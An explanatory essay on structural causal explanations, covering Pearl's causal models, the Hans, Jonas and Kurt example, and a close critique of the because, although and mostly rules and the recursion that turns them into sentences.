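# Answering why-questions from structural causal models, and what the answers reveal about learned models

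## Structural causal models and the kind of question they are asked

A structural causal explanation (SCE) is an answer in ordinary language to a question such as "Why is Hans's mobility bad?". A program builds the answer from a data set and a structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing which variables directly cause which others, and how strongly. Matej Zečević, Devendra Singh Dhami, Constantin Rothkopf and Kristian Kersting published the first version of the method in 2021. They claimed that every algorithm that learns a causal graph from data is interpretable, because anyone can use a causal graph to answer such questions. Assessing that claim requires understanding what these models contain and how narrow the "why" in the questions is.

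### Equations, arrows and interventions

The formalism comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model (SCM) consists of observed variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, a noise term $U_i$ for each of them, a probability distribution over the noise terms, and one function per variable:

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

Here $PA_i$ denotes the parents of $X_i$, which are its direct causes. The noise term, which many texts call an exogenous variable, represents every influence on $X_i$ that the modeller left out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph. In the standard case, the graph has no cycles, so no variable is its own indirect cause. The noise terms are also mutually independent, which amounts to assuming that no unmodelled factor directly affects more than one variable.

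The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which runs in one direction only, whereas an ordinary equation can be solved for any of its terms. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains that the parents and the noise determine $X_i$, and that this asymmetry does not depend on the numerical equality between the two sides. If health depends on age, a doctor who improves a patient's health does not make the patient younger, even though the equation could be solved for age.

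Pearl's do-operator, $do(X_i = x)$, defines an intervention as replacing the equation for $X_i$ with the constant $x$ and leaving all the other equations alone. On the graph, this removes every arrow into $X_i$ and keeps the arrows out of it. The distribution of another variable $Y$ in the altered model is written $P(Y \mid do(X_i = x))$. It generally differs from $P(Y \mid X_i = x)$, the distribution of $Y$ among individuals who happen to have the value $x$.

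### Hans, Jonas and Kurt

One small example runs through the work on SCEs. It has four variables: age, food habits, health and mobility. Arrows run from age to food habits, from age to health, from food habits to health, and from health to mobility. Age lowers health. The other three effects are positive: people learn to eat better as they get older, good food improves health, and good health improves mobility. (These are the signs in the December 2022 version of the method; the text of June 2022 prints two of them reversed.)

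The June 2022 version supplies a population of three people. On food habits, health and mobility, a higher score is better.

| | Age | Food habits | Health | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans | 80 | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Jonas | 20 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Kurt | 24 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Mean | 41.3 | 68.3 | 60 | 51.7 |

Hans is old and eats a little better than the average of the three, but his health and mobility are well below average. Given the graph, the signs and these numbers, the method should produce roughly this sentence: "Hans's mobility is poor because of his poor health ..." The words "because", "mostly" and "although" each come from a rule that the program applies to one parent at a time.

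### Direct and total effects

"Age lowers health" is an ambiguous statement in this graph, because age reaches health by two routes, one of which passes through food habits. Take any three variables arranged like that, with linear equations:

$$Z := aX + U_Z, \qquad Y := bX + cZ + U_Y$$

The direct effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $b$, the change in $Y$ per unit change of $X$ while $Z$ stays where it is. For the total effect we set $X$ to a new value and let $Z$ respond. Substituting the equation for $Z$ into the one for $Y$ gives

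$$Y = (b + ac)\,X + c\,U_Z + U_Y$$

and so the total effect is $b + ac$. In larger linear models the recipe is the same: multiply the coefficients along each directed path from cause to effect, then add up the products. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) cites work by Wright from 1934 for the fact that the coefficients fix these numbers. Readers who prefer calculus can use the description in *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011), where the total effect is the derivative of the effect variable with respect to the cause and the direct effect is the partial derivative, both with the error terms removed.

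The two can have opposite signs, and the Hans graph provides a case. Rödling, Zečević and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, put coefficients on the arrows for a simulation of patients over many years. Taken by themselves as a static model, their equations are

$$\text{food} = 0.5 \cdot \text{age}, \quad \text{health} = -0.2 \cdot \text{age} + 0.6 \cdot \text{food}, \quad \text{mobility} = 0.5 \cdot \text{health}$$

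plus noise. The direct effect of age on health is −0.2. The total effect is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1. Ten extra years cost two points of health if diet stays fixed. But ten extra years also bring five points of better food habits, which are worth three points of health, so the person ends up one point ahead.

The target sentence about Hans therefore relies on direct effects. With these coefficients, the total effect of age on health is positive, so someone reasoning from total effects could hardly blame Hans's poor health on his being eighty. SCEs use the number on the arrow, which for a linear SCM is the regression coefficient of the effect on that parent. Rödling and colleagues regard its sign as the most important thing about it.

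In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. If good food did less for the old than for the young, no single coefficient could describe the arrow from food habits to health, and the two effects would not simply add up. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that, in general, the total effect of moving a cause from $x^*$ to $x$ equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of the reverse move, from $x$ back to $x^*$. In a linear model, reversing the move only flips the sign of the direct effect, so this reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The SCE method assumes linearity, and its one coefficient per arrow depends on that assumption.

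### What "why" asks for

Pearl sorts causal questions on a three-rung ladder, which *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. The same coefficients show how much the answers differ between rungs.

One question about seeing is how much healthier people are than their neighbours when their food score is ten points higher. If food habits follow age almost exactly, these people are also about twenty years older. Their health is only about two points better, because they gain six points from food but lose four to age. The corresponding question about doing is how much health would improve if a public programme raised everybody's food score by ten points. Health would rise by six points, because the programme makes nobody older.

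Imagining concerns one person and a past that did not happen. For example, what would Hans's health have been if he had eaten as well as Jonas? To answer, we keep everything particular to Hans, including whatever his noise term stands for, and change only his food score, from 75 to 90. With a coefficient of 0.6, his health would have been 44 instead of 35. Pearl calls such a question a counterfactual, and much of the literature on causality associates "why" with counterfactuals.

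The why-questions in the SCE method are a different thing. Each one is a comparison. Take an individual's value $x_i$ of some variable $X$, a population value $\mu_X$, usually the mean, and one of the relations "less than" or "greater than", $R$. The why-question is then the statement

$$Q_X = R(x_i, \mu_X)$$

provided that the statement is true. "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" becomes 25 < 51.7, which holds, so the question is valid. The same question about Jonas is invalid, because 90 is not below the mean. In a footnote, Rödling and colleagues grant that researchers on causality often link "why" to counterfactuals, and add that SCEs take the word only from the phrasing of the question. Nothing in the definition asks what would have happened to Hans under other circumstances. An answer combines two ingredients, effects that hold for the whole population and the side of the mean on which this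 person's values fall.

The second ingredient makes every answer depend on who else is in the data. Removing Kurt from the table raises the mean food score from 68.3 to 82.5. Hans still scores 75 and the causal model is unchanged, but his food habits are now below average, so the clause "although his food habits are good" no longer holds. This matters little for a table of three people, but it could matter a good deal for patient records from a single clinic, where the average patient may be much sicker than the average person outside.

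### How the method developed

The first version, from October 2021, called the answers structural causal interpretations. A revision in June 2022 contained the table of Hans, Jonas and Kurt. By December 2022 the answers were called "explanations", and the work was set in explanatory interactive learning, in which a person reads a program's explanations and corrects the program where they look wrong. Rödling and colleagues, who describe the aim as bringing a technical causal model into line with an expert's, extended the method in June 2025 to data that change with time and to the behaviour of an agent in a simple video game. In April 2026, *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2026) combined the static and temporal versions under a new name. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting also newly contrast the method with large language models, whose fluent explanations they consider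 unfaithful to the process that generated the data. CAT still answers why-questions about individuals with a small set of rules and a recursion over the causes.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

A graph learner is an algorithm that estimates the causal graph behind a data set. The 2021 paper claims that all graph learners are interpretable, but "interpretable" has at least two meanings, and the claim is much stronger under one than under the other.

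In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish analysing a model to learn about the world, which they call scientific inference, from analysing it to check the model itself, which they call a model audit. They criticise interpretability research for often conflating the two. A convenient model for scientific inference is what they call elementwise representational, meaning that every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon.

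Their example is a researcher who predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils from their grades in Portuguese. Her linear model predicts a grade of 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is a pupil's distance from the average Portuguese grade. The constant 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese, and 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades. She then trains a neural network on all the available attributes, which reduces the squared error on unseen pupils from 16.0 to 8.9, but she can no longer say what fact about schools a given weight represents.

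An SCM is elementwise representational by design. It is meant to represent more than the grade model does, because its coefficients stand for causal effects, while the grade model's 0.77 stands only for an association. The −0.2 on the arrow from age to health is a statement about how ageing affects health, and it can be true or false. Anyone who has the model can read that statement off, and an SCE does this for one person at a time. In this sense the 2021 claim looks plausible. Carloni and colleagues reviewed 51 publications on causality and explainable AI and found a strand of work that similarly treats access to a system's causal model as already an explanation of the system.

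"Interpretable" can also mean that we can see how a model computes its output, and an SCE helps little with this. Some graph learners contain neural networks, but the SCE program uses only the finished graph, not the computation that produced it. It can report that Hans's health is poor because of his age, but it can't explain why the learner drew the arrow from age to health instead of reversing it or leaving it out. That depends on the learning algorithm and its training data, which the graph does not represent.

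In his dissertation, Freiesleben classifies explanations by whether they are associative or causal, and by whether they explain the machine-learning model or the phenomenon it models. An SCE is worded as a causal explanation of a phenomenon, here an old man's trouble with walking, but it is one only if the graph is right. If a learner has misplaced an arrow, the sentence about Hans may be false and still accurately report what the learner inferred from the data.

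## How one cause is judged: because, although and mostly

To explain Hans's poor health, the program looks at one arrow at a time. For the arrow from age to health it needs five numbers: the coefficient on the arrow, Hans's age, Hans's health, and the average of each in the data. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, call such a set of five numbers a causal scenario. With $c$ for the value of the cause, $e$ for the value of the effect and $\alpha$ for the coefficient, a causal scenario is the tuple

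$$(\alpha,\; c,\; e,\; \mu_C,\; \mu_E)$$

With the coefficients that Rödling and colleagues used in their simulation, Hans's age and health form the scenario (−0.2, 80, 35, 41.3, 60), and his food habits and health form the scenario (0.6, 75, 35, 68.3, 60). One of the comparisons is already settled, since the question "Why is Hans's health bad?" is valid only because 35 is below 60. The remaining step is to decide whether each parent contributed to his bad health or counteracted it.

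### The sign rule

In a linear SCM the decision follows from a short calculation. Hans's health obeys the equation for health. So do the averages, because averaging both sides of a linear equation over the whole data set leaves its form unchanged. Subtracting the averaged equation from Hans's own gives

$$e - \mu_E = \alpha_1 (c_1 - \mu_1) + \dots + \alpha_k (c_k - \mu_k) + (u - \mu_U)$$

The left side of the equation is the difference between Hans's health and the average. On the right side, each parent contributes its coefficient times the difference between Hans's value for that parent and the average, and the last term is the noise. Hans is 38.7 years older than average, so his age contributes −0.2 × 38.7 = −7.7 points of health. His food score is 6.7 points above average and contributes 0.6 × 6.7 = +4.0. His health is 25 points below average, so the noise term accounts for most of the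 gap, but the program judges the modelled parents regardless of how large the noise term is.

A parent whose contribution has the same sign as the left-hand side pushed the outcome in the direction it actually went, and it earns a "because". A parent whose contribution has the opposite sign worked against the outcome and earns an "although". Only signs matter for this, so the test is the sign of the product

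$$\alpha \cdot (c - \mu_C) \cdot (e - \mu_E)$$

with plus for "because" and minus for "although". If the parent's value is exactly average, the product is zero and neither word applies.

Zečević and colleagues reach the same verdicts by talking through the example instead of subtracting equations. They describe the test as checking whether the two observed values are surprising together, given the direction of the effect. They call the because-rule "excitation" and the although-rule "inhibition", after the two ways one neuron can act on another.

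Three signs make eight cases, and Hans, Jonas and Kurt supply examples of six of them.

| Coefficient | Cause | Effect | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | above mean | above mean | because | Jonas eats well and is healthy |
| + | above mean | below mean | although | Hans eats well and is unhealthy |
| + | below mean | above mean | although | none of the three |
| + | below mean | below mean | because | Kurt eats badly and is unhealthy |
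| − | above mean | above mean | although | none of the three |
| − | above mean | below mean | because | Hans is old and unhealthy |
| − | below mean | above mean | because | Jonas is young and healthy |
| − | below mean | below mean | although | Kurt is young and unhealthy |

The sign rule does not depend on the units or direction of the scales used to measure the variables, which will matter when we come to "mostly". Recording age in months multiplies Hans's distance from the mean by twelve and divides the coefficient by twelve, so no sign changes. If a clinic reverses its food habits scale so that high numbers are bad, the coefficient and the deviation both change sign, and their product stays the same.

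The drawback is that the verdict doesn't show how far a value is from the mean. Hans's food score is less than seven points above the average of three people, yet he gets the same "although his food habits are good" as somebody with a perfect score would. The rule sets no minimum distance from the mean, so a difference too small to matter can switch a parent between "because" and "although".

Explaining by signs is older than SCEs. Michael Wellman, in *Fundamental Concepts of Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1990), replaced the numbers in a probabilistic network with plus and minus signs on its arrows. A plus means that higher values of the parent make higher values of the child more likely, whatever the values of the other parents. Signs multiply along a chain of arrows. If one path to a variable gives a plus and another gives a minus, the combined sign is a question mark, because the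 net effect depends on magnitudes that the signs leave out. Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel, in *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-Based Approaches to Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1990), traced such signs from one variable to the next to explain to users how a piece of evidence had changed the probabilities.

The because-rule and the although-rule belong to this family, but they also compare one individual with a population, and they treat conflicting influences differently. Wellman's networks are used to predict which way an unknown variable will move, so a conflict leaves the answer open. In an SCE, the outcome is already known. Since Hans's health score is known to be 35, the program doesn't have to work out whether his age or his diet has the stronger effect. It only has to sort these two parents by whether their influence agrees with the result.

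### The rules as printed

Zečević and colleagues express the rules in first-order logic, but the formulas they print do not match the sign rule. Anyone who programs the method from the December 2022 text will get the Hans example backwards.

The formulas use two relations, $R_1$ and $R_2$, one of which is "less than" and the other "greater than". Let $s(\alpha)$ be the sign of the coefficient. Rewritten with $c$ for the cause and $e$ for the effect, the December 2022 rules are

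$$\text{because:}\quad R_1(s(\alpha), 0) \wedge \big(R_2(e, \mu_E) \vee R_1(c, \mu_C)\big)$$

$$\text{although:}\quad R_1(s(\alpha), 0) \wedge R_1(e, \mu_E) \wedge R_2(c, \mu_C)$$

The first condition makes $R_1$ "greater than" when the coefficient is positive. The because-rule then applies if the effect is below its mean *or* the cause is above its mean. Hans's food habits meet both criteria, so the formula assigns them a "because". When the coefficient is negative, $R_1$ is "less than", and the because-rule applies if the effect is above its mean or the cause is below its mean. Hans's age meets neither criterion, so the although-rule applies. The resulting sentence would be that Hans's health is bad because of his good food habits, although he is old.

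Another of the method's stock examples fails in the same way. The method is supposed to explain the low temperature on the Matterhorn, a mountain in the Alps, by the high altitude. Altitude lowers temperature, and the altitude is above average while the temperature is below. This is the same combination as Hans's age and health, so the December formula gives "although".

The October 2021 and June 2022 versions contain the same formulas with $c$ and $e$ swapped. In those versions the arrow ran from $Y$ to $X$, so $y$ was the value of the cause. The December text reverses the arrow to run from $X$ to $Y$, but leaves the lowercase letters in the because-rule and the although-rule in their old places. The mostly-rule also keeps the old direction and still has $Y$ as a parent of $X$.

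Undoing the exchange corrects the sentence about Hans, but the earlier formulas contain a separate error. For a positive coefficient, their because-rule applies if the cause is below its mean *or* the effect is above its mean. It should apply only if both values are on the same side of their means. The table compares the two printed formulas with the sign rule and shows the wrong verdicts in bold.

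| Coefficient, cause, effect | Sign rule | 2021 and June 2022 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, above, above | because | because | because |
| +, above, below | although | although | **because** |
| +, below, above | although | **because** | although |
| +, below, below | because | because | because |
| −, above, above | although | **because** | **because** |
| −, above, below | because | because | **although** |
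| −, below, above | because | **although** | because |
| −, below, below | although | **because** | **because** |

Each formula is wrong in four of the eight cases. The earlier one gives the right answers for Hans, because his three arrows happen to fall in rows where it is correct, but it gives wrong ones for his neighbours. It produces "Jonas is healthy *although* he is young", and both formulas produce "Kurt is unhealthy *because* he is young".

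A proof in the paper could have exposed the problem. Zečević and colleagues set out to show that the because-rule and the although-rule can never apply together. They code each scenario as three binary digits and list the combinations that each rule covers, six for "because" and two for "although". The proposition is true, since each formula is the negation of the other once the sign of the coefficient is given. But correct rules would cover four of the eight cases each. Moving a parent from one side of its mean to the other, with everything else fixed, should always change the verdict, so each "because" case should pair with an "although" case.

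Rödling and colleagues rewrote the rules in 2025, and the new version is correct. A parent gets a "because" if the coefficient is positive and both values lie on the same side of their reference values, or if the coefficient is negative and they lie on opposite sides. In the remaining combinations it gets an "although". These rules agree with the sign product in all eight rows. They are also symmetric in the two observed values, so swapping the letters would no longer cause an error.

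The answers that the papers present as correct, for Hans and for the Matterhorn, fit the sign rule and contradict the December formula. So the error is probably in the printed logic, not in the idea or in the program that Zečević and colleagues ran. Their 2026 paper on CAT lists the ability to capture the sign of a causal effect among the advantages of their approach, and both the because-rule and the although-rule depend on that sign.

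### Which cause gets "mostly"

When a variable has more than one parent, a third rule, which Zečević and colleagues call "preference", selects the parent whose coefficient is largest in absolute value and puts "mostly" in front of that parent's clause. In the Hans example, they assume that age affects health more strongly than food habits do, so the answer is that his health is "mostly due to his high age".

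The rule for "mostly" depends on units, unlike the sign rule. Suppose, for illustration, that health changes by −0.5 points per year of age and by 0.4 points per point of food habits. Age gets the "mostly" because its coefficient is larger in absolute value. If age is recorded in months instead, its coefficient becomes −0.5/12, or about −0.04, and "mostly" moves to food habits, although nothing about Hans, health or ageing has changed. The problem is hard to see in this example because ages in years and scores out of a hundred have similar ranges. It would be easier to see in a model with income in euros and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, where the ranges differ widely.

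The usual remedy is to standardise the variables. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its parent gives the effect of a typical difference between people, which doesn't depend on the parent's units. For the three people in the table, the standard deviations are 27.4 years for age and 21.0 for food habits, so age has the larger effect (13.7 against 8.4) whether it is measured in years or months.

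The rule has a second fault, which standardisation does not fix. Its coefficients describe the whole population, so everybody gets the same "mostly". The contributions from the equation above, however, differ between people. With the coefficients −0.5 and 0.4, they are as follows, in points of health relative to the average.

| | From age | From food habits | Actual distance from mean health |
|---|---|---|---|
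| Hans | −19.3 | +2.7 | −25 |
| Jonas | +10.7 | +8.7 | +35 |
| Kurt | +8.7 | −11.3 | −10 |

The rule marks age in all three rows. Age is the larger contribution for Hans and Jonas, but not for Kurt, whose poor food habits lower his health by 11.3 points while his youth raises it by 8.7. Worse, Kurt's age did not harm his health, so the sign rule has already put it under "although". The papers' scheme for turning rules into words allows "mostly" before both "because" and "although" clauses, so the answer to "Why is Kurt's health bad?" would be something like "because of his poor food habits, and mostly although he is young", which is barely grammatical and hard to interpret.

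This happens in Hans's case with the coefficients from the simulation. The coefficient is 0.6 for food habits and −0.2 for age, so the rule attaches "mostly" to food habits and doesn't produce the familiar sentence about Hans's high age. That sentence would still be reasonable, because age influences Hans more than food does. The contributions computed earlier were −7.7 from age and +4.0 from food, since Hans is much further from the average in age than in diet.

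In the June 2022 text, Zečević and colleagues explain "mostly" as a general statement about the SCM, namely that age has a stronger effect than food habits. Rödling and colleagues likewise write that their method bases explanations on the direction of effects, and possibly their strength, but not on a combination of those effects with a person's values. One advantage of this approach is that two patients with the same pattern of highs and lows get the same explanation. Another is that a doctor who disagrees with a "mostly" is disagreeing with a coefficient, which a modeller can correct.

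But "his health is bad, mostly due to his high age" is about one man, and readers will take it that way. It also suggests that something else made his health a little worse. In Hans's case, the only other causal parent of health made it better, so "mostly" ranks his age above a factor that had the opposite effect.

A better rule would assign "mostly" to the parent with the largest contribution $|\alpha (c - \mu_C)|$ among those given a "because". Contributions are in units of the effect, so measuring age in months or years makes no difference, and they are calculated for each individual. Kurt's food habits would get "mostly", or the program could omit the word, since they are his only "because". Even under this rule, "mostly" could overstate a cause's share, since the largest of five nearly equal causes might account for only about a fifth of the result.

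Rödling and colleagues kept the mostly-rule but demoted it to one of several complementary rules that a user may add when needed. They treat the because-rule and the although-rule as fundamental. This ranking seems right, given how differently the rules behave.

### Compared with whom

All these verdicts depend on the reference value, and a comparison with something other than the average can call for a different answer.

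Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2021) uses structural models to define what counts as an answer to a contrastive why-question. Someone may ask why one thing happened rather than another that could have happened in the same situation, or why one thing happened in this situation while something else happened in another. In both cases, Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in requiring the answer to cite a difference. If two patients are both eighty, age can't explain why one is less mobile than the other, however much it affects mobility in general.

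The why-questions of the SCE method resemble a comparison between Hans's situation and that of an average patient, who need not be a real patient in the table. The sign rule meets Lipton's requirement, because a parent on which Hans is exactly average is left out of the explanation. Miller requires more than a difference. His account builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation, under which, roughly, the outcome has to change when the cause does, at least while certain other variables stay fixed. The sign rule uses only the direction of a parent's effect. With the illustrative coefficients, giving Hans an average age would raise his health from 35 to 54.3, still below the average of 60. His age therefore explains part of the contrast, but the "because" does not show how much.

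Whether Kurt's age counts as a reason for his bad health depends on whom he is compared with. He is 24, well below the average age of 41.3, so compared with the average, his health is bad *although* he is young. Compared with Jonas, who is 20, Kurt is older, and his age becomes a reason for his worse health. His age contributes only 2 points, compared with 20 from his diet, but the sign rule would report both as a plain "because". Both answers about age are correct, but they answer different questions, and a program that always uses the mean can answer only one of them.

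A doctor might well prefer another reference group. If she wants to know why Hans walks badly *for a man of eighty*, she should compare him with other eighty-year-olds. His age then equals the average and contributes zero, so the explanation has to come from his food habits or from something outside the model. The definitions permit this, since they only require the mean of some set of samples. The choice of set is therefore part of the question, and a doctor who doesn't know which set the program used can't tell what the answer means.

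Rödling and colleagues loosened the definition further by letting the reference be any population statistic. They mention the tenth percentile as an example, which would let a user ask why someone is among the least mobile tenth of patients. This is useful for finding serious cases, but if the same statistic applies to the causes, poor health can count as good. A patient might have mobility in the lowest 5 per cent and health worse than that of 85 per cent of patients, which is still above the tenth percentile. Because the coefficient is positive, the cause is above its reference value and the effect is below, the verdict is that he moves badly *although* his health is good.

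Medians are safer, but they change the answers. In the table of three, the median food score is 75, which is Hans's score, so his food habits no longer count for or against anything. The median mobility is 40, which is Kurt's score, so "Why is Kurt's mobility bad?" is no longer a valid question.

For a linear SCM, the mean has a technical advantage over these alternatives. Putting the means of the parents and the noise into the equation gives exactly the mean of the effect, so a person's distance from the average splits into contributions that add up. Medians and percentiles do not generally fit the equation in this way, and when they do not, the contributions no longer add up to the difference they are supposed to explain. For example, somebody at the tenth percentile of both age and food habits would be young and badly fed, so their health need not be at the tenth percentile. A user who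 wants to ask about extreme cases can use the percentile to choose the patients and the mean to judge the causes.

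## Repeating the step up the causal graph and putting the result into words

For the arrow from health to mobility, the because-rule yields only that Hans's mobility is bad because of his bad health. To reach his age and his diet, the program treats health as the next thing to explain. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Establishes a Common Ground Between Machine Learning and Causality*, the June 2022 revision of their paper, define the complete answer by a recursion, a formula that refers back to itself. In slightly simplified notation it is

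$$E(Q_X) = \Big(\bigoplus_{Z \in PA_X} V(Z \to X),\ \bigoplus_{Z \in PA_X} E(Q_Z)\Big)$$

with $E(Q_X) = \varnothing$ if $X$ has no parents. $Q_X$ is the why-question about $X$, $V(Z \to X)$ is the verdict of the three rules on the parent $Z$, and $\bigoplus$ joins results into a list. The first half of the bracket collects the verdicts on all parents of $X$. The second half poses a why-question about each parent in turn, asking why it is low if it lies below its mean and why it is high if it lies above. A variable without parents returns the empty set, and that branch ends.

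Each verdict consists of three numbers, one for each of the rules "because", "although" and "mostly". A zero means the rule does not apply. For the first two rules, −1 stands for a low value of the parent and 1 for a high value, so (−1, 0, 0) means "because of the low value of this parent".

### Hans and Kurt, line by line

The table applies the formula to the question "Why is Hans's mobility bad?", using the population of three and the papers' assumption that age has a larger coefficient than food habits.

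| Call | Question | Arrow judged | Code | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mobility: 25 < 51.7 | health → mobility | (−1, 0, 0) | because of his bad health |
| 2 | Health: 35 < 60 | age → health | (1, 0, 1) | mostly because of his high age |
| | | food habits → health | (0, 1, 0) | although his food habits are good |
| 3 | Age: 80 > 41.3 | none | ∅ | |
| 4 | Food habits: 75 > 68.3 | age → food habits | (1, 0, 0) | because of his high age |
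| 5 | Age: 80 > 41.3 | none | ∅ | |

Calls 1 and 2 together give the familiar sentence: Hans moves badly because his health is poor, mostly due to his old age, although he eats well. Call 4 adds that his food habits are good because he is old, which the familiar sentence omits.

In the run that Zečević and colleagues print, the question about food habits returns the empty set, as if food habits had no parents. They say in their appendix that an explanation should not repeat causes. Age and food habits have already appeared as causes of health, so the program leaves out the arrow between them. The formula contains no such restriction. The program does give the missing reason when asked directly. The reference answer to "Why is Hans's nutrition good?" is that he is older.

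The omission is harmless for Hans, but for Kurt it removes something a doctor might want to know. Kurt's mobility of 40 is below the mean, so the question is valid, and his health gets the code (−1, 0, 0), as Hans's did. His food habits also get (−1, 0, 0), because both his diet and his health are poor. His age gets (0, −1, 1): he is young, which should have helped. Without the misplaced "mostly", the answer is "Kurt's mobility is bad because of his bad health, which is due to his bad food habits, although he is young." This mentions his youth only as a point in his favour. But people in this model learn to eat better as they get older, so the omitted verdict is that Kurt eats badly *because* he is young.

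### Why the program always finishes, and how long it can take

Every call moves from a variable to one of its parents. In a graph without cycles, no variable can occur twice on the same route, so with $n$ variables a route reaches a variable without parents after at most $n-1$ arrows. Zečević and colleagues use this argument to prove that the recursion terminates.

The proof fails if the graph contains a cycle. Rödling and colleagues suggest that the method could also handle cyclic graphs if the program filtered out loops when it put the explanation into words. But with the original recursion, the program would loop forever and never reach the wording stage. Their extended version avoids this by limiting the recursion depth and preventing the same variable from being attached twice.

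Finishing eventually is a weak guarantee. Take the densest possible graph, in which every variable is a parent of all later ones, and let $T(k)$ be the number of calls needed to explain the $k$-th variable. The program makes one call for the variable itself and then explains each of its predecessors from scratch:

$$T(k) = 1 + T(1) + \dots + T(k-1)$$

Since $T(1) = 1$, the next values are 2, 4 and 8, and in general $T(n) = 2^{n-1}$. Explaining the last of 20 variables takes 524,288 calls, although there are only 20 different questions. The extra calls come from answering the same question again on every route that leads to it, as with Hans's age in calls 3 and 5.

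A program that stores each answer needs only 20 calls and evaluates each of the 190 arrows once. Sparse graphs take little computing even without storage, and a chain of 20 variables takes 20 calls. Long computing times can therefore be avoided, but the length of the answer is harder to fix. The full answer for the dense graph has 524,287 clauses, one for every call after the first when answers aren't stored. If each cause may appear only once, the answer shrinks to 19 clauses, which is still a very long sentence and leaves out the results for 171 of the 190 arrows.

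This helps explain the remark by Rödling and colleagues that SCEs "work for small data only". The number of variables has to be small, as they say later, but the number of patients hardly matters once the model is given, because the recursion needs the rest of the population only for its means. They worry that readers will get lost in nested explanations as the variables multiply, so they suggest writing a separate sentence for each variable.

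### What a chain of answers implies

Someone who reads that Hans's mobility is bad because of his health, and that his health is bad because of his age, will conclude that his age contributed to his bad mobility. The sign rule supports that conclusion and also applies to chains that contain an "although".

Take a path $X_0 \to X_1 \to \dots \to X_k$ with coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$, and let $d_i$ be the distance of this person's $X_i$ from its mean. The verdict on each arrow is the sign of $\alpha_i\, d_{i-1}\, d_i$, with plus for "because" and minus for "although". Multiplying all the verdicts along the path gives the sign of

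$$(\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_k)\; d_0\; \big(d_1^2 \cdots d_{k-1}^2\big)\; d_k$$

When the links along a path are multiplied together, each middle variable occurs twice, once as an effect and once as a cause, so its distance from the mean is squared and cannot change the sign. The result is the sign rule applied to the first and last variables, with the product of the coefficients as the effect. An even number of "although" links therefore means the first cause favoured the outcome along this path, and an odd number means it worked against the outcome.

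Consider a 25-year-old with a food score of 85 and a health score of 30, judged against the averages in the table. His health is bad although he eats well, and he eats well although he is young. By the rule, these two "although" links mean that his youth contributed to his bad health along this path, despite his good diet. With the coefficients from the simulation, he would eat even better if he were older. Being 16.3 years younger than average lowers his food score by about 8 points, and this in turn lowers his health score by about 5 points.

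Rödling and colleagues use the same multiplication when they let a user hide a middle variable. The program replaces the arrows on either side with a single arrow, whose coefficient is the product of their coefficients, and then applies the rules to it. Hiding Hans's health gives coefficients of −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 for age and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for food habits. The explanation is then that his mobility is bad because of his high age, although he eats well, as the longer chain implied.

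The derivation has one gap. If a middle variable is exactly average, both of its arrows get a zero, so their product is zero, even though the first cause may have had an effect that something else cancelled.

It also covers only one path at a time. Hans's age affects his mobility through health alone, and also through food habits and then health. The first path has two "because" links, so along it his age contributed to his bad mobility. The second has three links, one of them an "although", so along it his age worked against the bad mobility. The signs of the links don't show which path was stronger. The program drops the arrow from age to food habits, so the finished sentence doesn't show that the second path exists.

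### From codes to a sentence

The wording scheme turns a "because" code into "Y because of X being low" or "being high", and an "although" code into "Y although X is low" or "is high". The third code puts "mostly" in front of either. Zečević and colleagues note that the adjectives have to suit the context. For example, a mountain with a low temperature is "cold", and a driving style with a low value is "bad".

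Those adjectives come from outside the model. The causal graph and the data establish that Hans scores 35 for health and that the average is 60, but not that a low score is undesirable. Someone has to specify which adjectives describe high and low values of each variable. If a clinic reverses a scale, the verdicts stay the same, as in the earlier food habits example, but the program will describe healthy patients as unhealthy until someone also swaps the adjectives.

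Zečević and colleagues write that the codes uniquely identify the finished sentence. This claim is somewhat too strong even with an agreed vocabulary, as one of their reference answers shows. It describes the patient Kurt as "mostly" not recovering because of his bad pre-conditions, although he got treatment. Under the scheme, "mostly" should come before "because", where it ranks the causes, but here it comes before "not recover" and suggests that he recovered a little.

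Recovering the codes from the sentence is even less reliable. The 2026 paper on CAT by Zečević and colleagues, which retains the recursion, lists the separation of direct from indirect causes as one of the approach's strengths. The nested list keeps them separate by putting direct causes at the first level and their causes below. The English wording can blur this distinction. "Although his food habits are good" could qualify Hans's bad health or his bad mobility, and a graph in which diet affected mobility directly would produce the same words, except that "mostly" would appear in a different position. A user who wants to correct an arrow would do better to see the list or the graph beside the sentence.

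The ban on repeated causes also needs a more exact definition. Suppose age affects both food habits and health, which each affect mobility but not each other. If the program may name each cause only once, it lists age under whichever of the two it handles first, so the column order in a spreadsheet could decide whether Hans's age explains his diet or his health. If the program only has to skip arrows between two causes of the same variable, which is how the appendix justifies the omission for Hans, age appears under both. Both readings give the same result on Hans's original graph, which may be why the difference went unnoticed.

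### When there is no explanation

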